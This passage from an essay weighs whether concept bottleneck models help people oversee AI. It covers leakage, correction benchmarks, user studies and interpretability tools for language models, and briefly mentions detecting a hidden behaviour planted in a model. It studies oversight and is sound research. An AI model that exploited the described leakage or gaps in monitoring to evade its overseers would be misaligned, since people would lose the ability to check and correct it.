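Comparing weights can be especially misleading. Suppose five named concepts each add 1 to the score for a species, while the 500 unnamed units each add 0.02. The named concepts contribute 5 and the unnamed units contribute 10, so an overseer who read only the largest weights would miss two thirds of the score.

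The two models predict the named concepts about equally well, so most of the hybrid's advantage of almost 26 percentage points must come from information outside those concepts. That information could be the shape of the beak, which would be harmless, or the background of the photograph, which could cause errors in other settings. In a model that scores job applicants, it could be the applicant's gender.

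Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that a strict model can't fully explain an answer that depends on missing concepts either. This is a reasonable argument for using the hybrid to identify birds. However, a person can inspect every value behind a yes-or-no bottleneck's answer, right or wrong, and only some of the values behind a hybrid's answer. That difference may matter more than the gain in accuracy when the decision is about someone's job or liberty.

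Even if correcting a concept improves the model's answers, the concept may not have the right meaning. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* examines the design that gives each concept one vector for "present" and another for "absent". Because training includes corrections, the model can learn to put more information about the answer into whichever vector is right for the image. A correction then improves the answer partly by supplying this extra information, not just by fixing the concept. The paper calls this *alignment leakage* and reports it on two of five data sets, including the birds. It can't occur in the same form in a hybrid that replaces each named concept with a plain 0 or 1.

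An auditor can use Debot and Marra's test for side channels to measure how often the unnamed units change the answer. The auditor can also look for a particular attribute, such as gender, by training a probe on the units, removing what the probe finds and checking whether the answers change. But probing works only for attributes that somebody thought to test, and 500 units can encode many others.

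## Measuring whether people oversee the model better

A concept layer can pass every faithfulness test and still not help the radiologist who uses it. The radiologist may never look at the findings, or may trust a wrong grade because the list of findings looks thorough. A developer who gives up accuracy to improve oversight therefore also has to measure whether oversight improves.

### What would count as a gain

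Overseers gain something if they can predict the model's behaviour better than they could with an opaque model, catch more of its errors, or correct it with less work. *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives formulas for prediction and correction:

prediction gain = P(correct prediction | explanation) − P(correct prediction | no explanation)

debugging gain = P(error fixed | explanation) − P(error fixed | no explanation)

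These formulas measure what the explanation adds. Training a model in legible terms also changes the model, however, so the developer needs a comparison with the opaque model they would otherwise have used. Skirzyński and colleagues use

gain = accuracy of the concept model after corrections − accuracy of the opaque model

A concept model that improves from 70% to 85% with corrections still scores 3 points lower than an opaque model that gets 88% without help.

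### Robots with known parts

Skirzyński and colleagues measured this gain on pictures of cartoon robots, which a model sorts into two types, Glorps and Drents. The 7,680 robots differ in nine body parts, such as the head, antennae and knees. The researchers wrote the rule that classifies robots by their body parts, so they know exactly which concepts matter. The pictures are only 32 pixels wide, and the concept predictor detects knees no better than chance.

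The table shows accuracy when someone supplies the true values of the concepts. A procedure picks the concepts whose correction is most likely to change the answer and skips robots whose answer is unlikely to change.

| Model | No corrections | Up to one concept per robot | All uncertain concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque network | 88% | – | – |
| Bottleneck with the right concepts | 84.5% | 91.8% | 92.0% |
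| Bottleneck with concepts listed from a limited sample | 77.6% | 83.5% | 85.7% |
| Bottleneck with the same list, labelled by CLIP | 71.9% | 60.8% | 53.6% |
| Bottleneck with concepts written by a language model | 72.7% | 66.6% | 64.1% |

With the right concepts, the gain is about four points, and a single correction per robot achieves nearly all of it.

The limited sample imitates annotators who have seen only six of the ten kinds of feet. The rule depends on whether feet are pointy or flat, but these annotators list the six kinds as separate concepts. In the test, 40% of the robots have one of the other four kinds. For these robots, every foot concept is correctly "absent", so the model cannot record whether the feet are pointy. After all corrections, the model is correct on 77% of these robots and 92% of the rest.

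Designs that let extra information past the concepts didn't beat the opaque network either. In the design with one vector for "present" and one for "absent", a probe fitted to robots with unfamiliar feet could read the shape of those feet from the vectors with 99% accuracy. But a probe fitted to robots with familiar feet was only 30% to 90% accurate on the unfamiliar ones. The label predictor had also learned only from familiar feet, and it made little use of the information. Leakage that fills a gap in the concept list may therefore fail on the unfamiliar cases where an overseer most needs it.

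A change that improves unaided accuracy can also make a model harder to correct. The researchers added a plausible but false constraint, that having knees never counts against being a Glorp, which in effect removed knees from the calculation. Without corrections, the constrained model was more accurate than the unconstrained one because it no longer relied on a concept it couldn't detect. But correcting every concept raised its accuracy by only one or two points, while the unconstrained model gained about eight and became the more accurate of the two.

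### Giving a model its own answers back

Entering the true concept values made the last two models in the table less accurate. To find out why, Skirzyński and colleagues used a self-answer test. If a model gives "round head" a score of 0.93, for example, the tester rounds this to "present" and enters it as if a person had made a correction. Rounding doesn't change which concepts the model predicts for the robot, so its accuracy shouldn't change either, unless its answer also depends on something in the exact score.

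The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on the robots that the procedure selected for correction.

| Concepts in the bottleneck | Model's own rounded answers | True values |
|---|---|---|
| The right concepts | 0.0 | +25.4 |
| Listed from a limited sample | 0.0 | +27.7 |
| The same list, labelled by CLIP | −11.3 | −14.7 |
| Written by a language model | −7.8 | −7.8 |
| Single words chosen by CLIP | −5.2 | −5.2 |

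For the machine-made concepts, using the true value was no better than using the model's own answer. The models had been relying on leakage, which any correction removes. A developer can detect leakage this way without concept labels. However, these models use the label-free design, where a correction sets the score near the top or bottom of its usual range, so some of the loss may come from combinations of extreme scores that were rare in the label predictor's training data.

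The test also needs the comparison with true values. The two-vector design lost 16.4 points on its own answers even with the right concepts, but gained 18.0 points when it was given the true values, so its concepts were still worth correcting.

The pattern also appeared on real images. On images of skin lesions, correcting every concept that clinicians had annotated raised the human-labelled model's accuracy from 69.0% to 83.8%, while a label-free model fell from 69.7% to 60.0% after two corrections. On images of 25 bird species, correcting every concept raised the human-labelled model's accuracy from 39.6% to 70.6% and lowered the label-free model's from 84.8% to 44.5%. Someone who compared only unaided accuracy would have chosen the label-free bird model, even though correcting its concepts made it less accurate.

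A leakage score can miss this kind of failure. One of the four designs that Skirzyński and colleagues tested, an energy-based bottleneck, scored 0.0017 for task leakage, compared with 0.052 for the simple bottleneck. It scored so low because it predicts the type directly from the image, without using its concepts, until somebody corrects one. After a correction it switches to the concepts, and with machine-made concepts its performance on the corrected robots fell by about 40 points or more. A low leakage score is therefore reassuring only if the output depends on the concepts.

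### An overseer who is sometimes wrong

The 92.0% result assumes an overseer who never makes a mistake. Skirzyński and colleagues also tested two fallible overseers. The first was a simulated expert who is right about each concept 80% of the time. The second was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small language model that looked at a sharper picture of each robot and also averaged about 80% accuracy. The simulated expert's corrections brought 42% of the improvement that perfect corrections did, and the language model's brought only 11%.

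The language model's errors were concentrated on the knees, where it was right half the time. The concept predictor was also right about knees half the time, so the expert's answers improved accuracy on that concept by 30 points, while the language model's answers didn't improve it. When the researchers swapped only the two overseers' answers about knees, their results swapped too. Average accuracy is thus a poor guide to overseers' usefulness, because they have to be accurate on the concepts that the model they oversee gets wrong.

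The expert's results are less encouraging than the 42% figure. With the right concepts and up to one correction per robot, the model reached 88.6%, barely above the opaque network's 88%. With more corrections it fell to 86.0%, probably because the expert is right only 80% of the time and introduced errors into concepts that the model predicts more reliably. In this benchmark, almost all of the advantage over an opaque network depended on having an overseer who is right more than 80% of the time.

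Many papers report the benefits of human intervention without involving a human. In a test on cancer imaging, *Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (2026) replaced every wrong concept with its true value. This improved the ranking of malignant and benign cases by 0.139 for lung nodules but only 0.011 for breast masses, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The paper acknowledges that the test assumes someone already knows which concepts are wrong. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) raises accuracy by 12 to 14 points by adding a typical concept of the correct class to each image's description. This comes close to giving the model the answer, and a real overseer who already knew the correct class wouldn't need the model.

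### Checking Sudoku boards

Corrections can also save work. Government agencies check whether forms are complete, and a model could handle the clear cases and pass the rest to a person. Skirzyński and colleagues simulate this task with completed Sudoku boards in varied handwriting. A board is valid if each of its nine rows, nine columns and nine blocks contains every digit once, which gives 27 concepts. The model labels a board only when its confidence passes a threshold set to make 99% of its labels right.

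Without help, the simple bottleneck labelled 79.8% of the boards, the other three concept designs between 53% and 80%, and the opaque network 2.6%.

To count the human effort, the researchers use

work saved = share of boards labelled − average share of concepts a person checks

The simple bottleneck labelled 84.0% of the boards when a person checked up to three concepts on each board it had deferred. Subtracting the 2.1% of all concepts that the person checked gives 81.9% of the work saved. Letting the person check everything raised the share of labelled boards to 88.5% but reduced the work saved to 74.5%, which is less than with no checking.

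The extra checks helped little because the final stage had not quite learned the rule. A board that breaks any constraint is invalid, but the final stage gave boards with two broken constraints an average 89% chance of being valid. About 42% of the deferred boards therefore stayed deferred even with 27 correct concept values. In Sudoku, a developer can write the rule into the final stage. When the researchers did this and flipped 30% of the training labels, the model lost no accuracy, while the opaque network lost about 20 points.

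Small errors in the concepts also add up. At a lower image resolution, concept prediction accuracy fell from 97.5% to 92.3%, but the share of boards with at least one wrong concept rose from 25% to 59%. The share of boards that the simple bottleneck could label without help fell to 58.8%.

Legibility may not be the main reason for the gap between 80% and 3%. The concept models learned from 27 extra labels on each of 600 training boards, and the simple bottleneck's architecture already grouped the cells into rows, columns and blocks. The opaque network had to learn all of this from one label per board. A fairer comparison would use a network that also learns to report the 27 constraints but computes its answer separately, like the network that did best on birds in the original bottleneck experiments.

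### When people can see the formula

None of these overseers was a person. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. Some participants saw the model's formula, which in its simplest version used only the floor area and the number of bathrooms. Others saw the same predictions without the formula, so only the presentation could make a difference.

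People who saw the two-factor formula were clearly better at guessing what the model would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw an opaque model with eight factors, even though following the model would usually have improved their estimates.

Seeing the model's formula generally made people worse at correcting its errors. The researchers included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model badly overpriced because it added $350,000 per bathroom. In the first two experiments, people who could see the formula stayed closer to the inflated price than people who couldn't. The difference disappeared in the third experiment, where participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model. It returned in the fourth, but not for participants who saw a warning that the apartment was unusual. The researchers suspect that the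 formula distracted people from the apartment's details.

The researchers had used the formula to discover that extra bathrooms would make the model's prediction wrong, which would have been harder with an opaque model, so they don't conclude that developers should hide formulas. A readable model may therefore help an auditor who has time to look for weaknesses more than a user who judges one case after another. The experiments covered only one kind of task, and the participants were not property experts.

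The result fits other work on explanations. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a study of more than 1,500 people in which explanations made participants more likely to accept an AI's answer, even when it was wrong. Explanations didn't improve performance significantly over showing only how confident the AI was.

### People with a concept bottleneck

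A concept bottleneck model, unlike a formula for apartment prices, lets users correct the concept values it relies on. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) gave such a model to 12 dermatology specialists and trainees, who each diagnosed ten skin lesions. Seven of them changed at least one concept value. Their changes often made the values more accurate but generally didn't improve the model's diagnoses. Participants who made changes diagnosed correctly 78.6% of the time, compared with 78.0% for the others.

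Participants showed signs of trusting the model too much. When they changed nothing, they agreed with it 82% of the time, although it was right about only 70% of the images. When they did make changes, they had agreed with its original answer 66% of the time, so the people who explored the model may have had a better sense of when to doubt it. The study had only 12 participants, so these differences are only suggestive.

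Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, ran two much larger studies, with 705 people in total. Participants decided whether emails were fraudulent in one study and told apart two species of sparrow in the other. The bottleneck model used six concepts in each, such as "time pressure" for emails and "striped chest" for birds, and correctly classified eight of the ten items each person saw.

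| What participants saw | Emails classified correctly | Sparrows classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 76% | 73% |
| The model's answer | 81% | 79% |
| The answer and the concepts | 83% | 82% |
| The answer and concepts they could change | 83% | 83% |

For a developer, the relevant comparison is between the second row and the last two, because an opaque model can also give an answer. These differences are two to four points, and none is statistically significant.

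Seeing the concepts helped people most clearly when the model was wrong about an email. People who saw only the model's answer classified 55% of these emails correctly, while those who also saw the concepts classified 68% correctly, a debugging gain of 0.13. The opposite happened with the apartments. This may be because six short labels are easier to compare with an email than a formula is with an apartment, but nobody has tested the two side by side.

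With sparrows, participants changed 33% of the wrong concepts and only 5% of the right ones. But about a third of the people who could change concepts never did. Excluding them raises accuracy on sparrows to 86%, significantly better than with the model's answer alone. People who choose to engage are probably more careful anyway, so this comparison is biased. However, Bogani and colleagues point out that the same exclusion made no difference with emails. They suggest that concept models help most when the task feels difficult, the concepts are easy to see and people use the controls.

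Even a significant improvement over people working alone might not justify keeping a person involved. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. On average, people with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. Where the papers had also tested the AI alone, the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The improvement over people alone was larger in studies where the AI gave explanations, but those studies may have differed in other ways.

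Given an average like this, a study of oversight should report how well the model does alone. In the sparrow and email studies, people with concepts scored 82% to 83% and the model alone scored 80%, so the combination was at least no worse. But the average doesn't settle whether oversight is worthwhile, because a hospital might accept slightly lower accuracy if a person prevents the worst errors.

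### What remains untested for language models

For large language models, most of the evidence on oversight comes from tools that interpret ordinary models after training. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested three of these tools, including sparse autoencoders and the natural language autoencoders described earlier. It measured prediction gain, with an AI agent as the overseer.

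They first collected surprising behaviour by ordinary models. For example, Gemma 3 27B misread a line of code that picks a random number and claimed the result would be between 2 and 9, when it could be as high as 11. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the code's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". The overseer, Claude Opus 4.8, read the original conversation and judged whether such a change to the prompt would alter the behaviour.

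None of the tools improved its predictions, and the result was the same with overseers from two other companies. The tools' outputs usually included both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. For the changes that altered the behaviour, descriptions from the natural language autoencoder included the causal link only 0.6% of the time. In earlier tests, the same kinds of tools had helped an agent find a hidden behaviour that researchers had planted in a model. Tools that help find planted behaviours may therefore be little help in predicting ordinary ones.

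A model with built-in concepts might do better, but Steerling-8B's breakdown of a word's score covers only the last step of the computation, whereas a change to the prompt affects every step. When Madsen and colleagues studied the Atlas labels, they didn't ask people to predict, catch or correct anything the model does.

The amount of information is another obstacle. Participants in the sparrow study saw six concepts, and a third of the participants who could change them never did. Steerling-8B uses up to 32 named concepts for each token, so an answer of 300 tokens could involve 9,600 named activations. A person or program has to choose which ones to show, and could leave out the one that matters.

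A proper test would compare two language models trained with the same data and compute, one with a concept layer and one without. Overseers of both would predict the effects of changes to the prompt, look for planted faults and try to correct them, while researchers timed them. Overseers of the model without the layer should have the usual alternatives, such as reading the model's written reasoning or just running the changed prompt. Karvonen and colleagues note that anyone with access to a model can run the changed prompt, so a concept layer has to offer something that this doesn't, such as pointing to a cause nobody had thought to test.

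The results for small classifiers probably carry over best to systems in which a language model answers a fixed list of questions about a case and a written rule turns the answers into a decision. Skirzyński and colleagues count these as concept bottlenecks, and a person can check each answer. The results are much harder to extrapolate to a model that writes a long proof or a large program. The user studies all relied on people being able to look at a sparrow or an email and form their own opinion. None tested whether readable concepts help an overseer who can't judge the answer independently.
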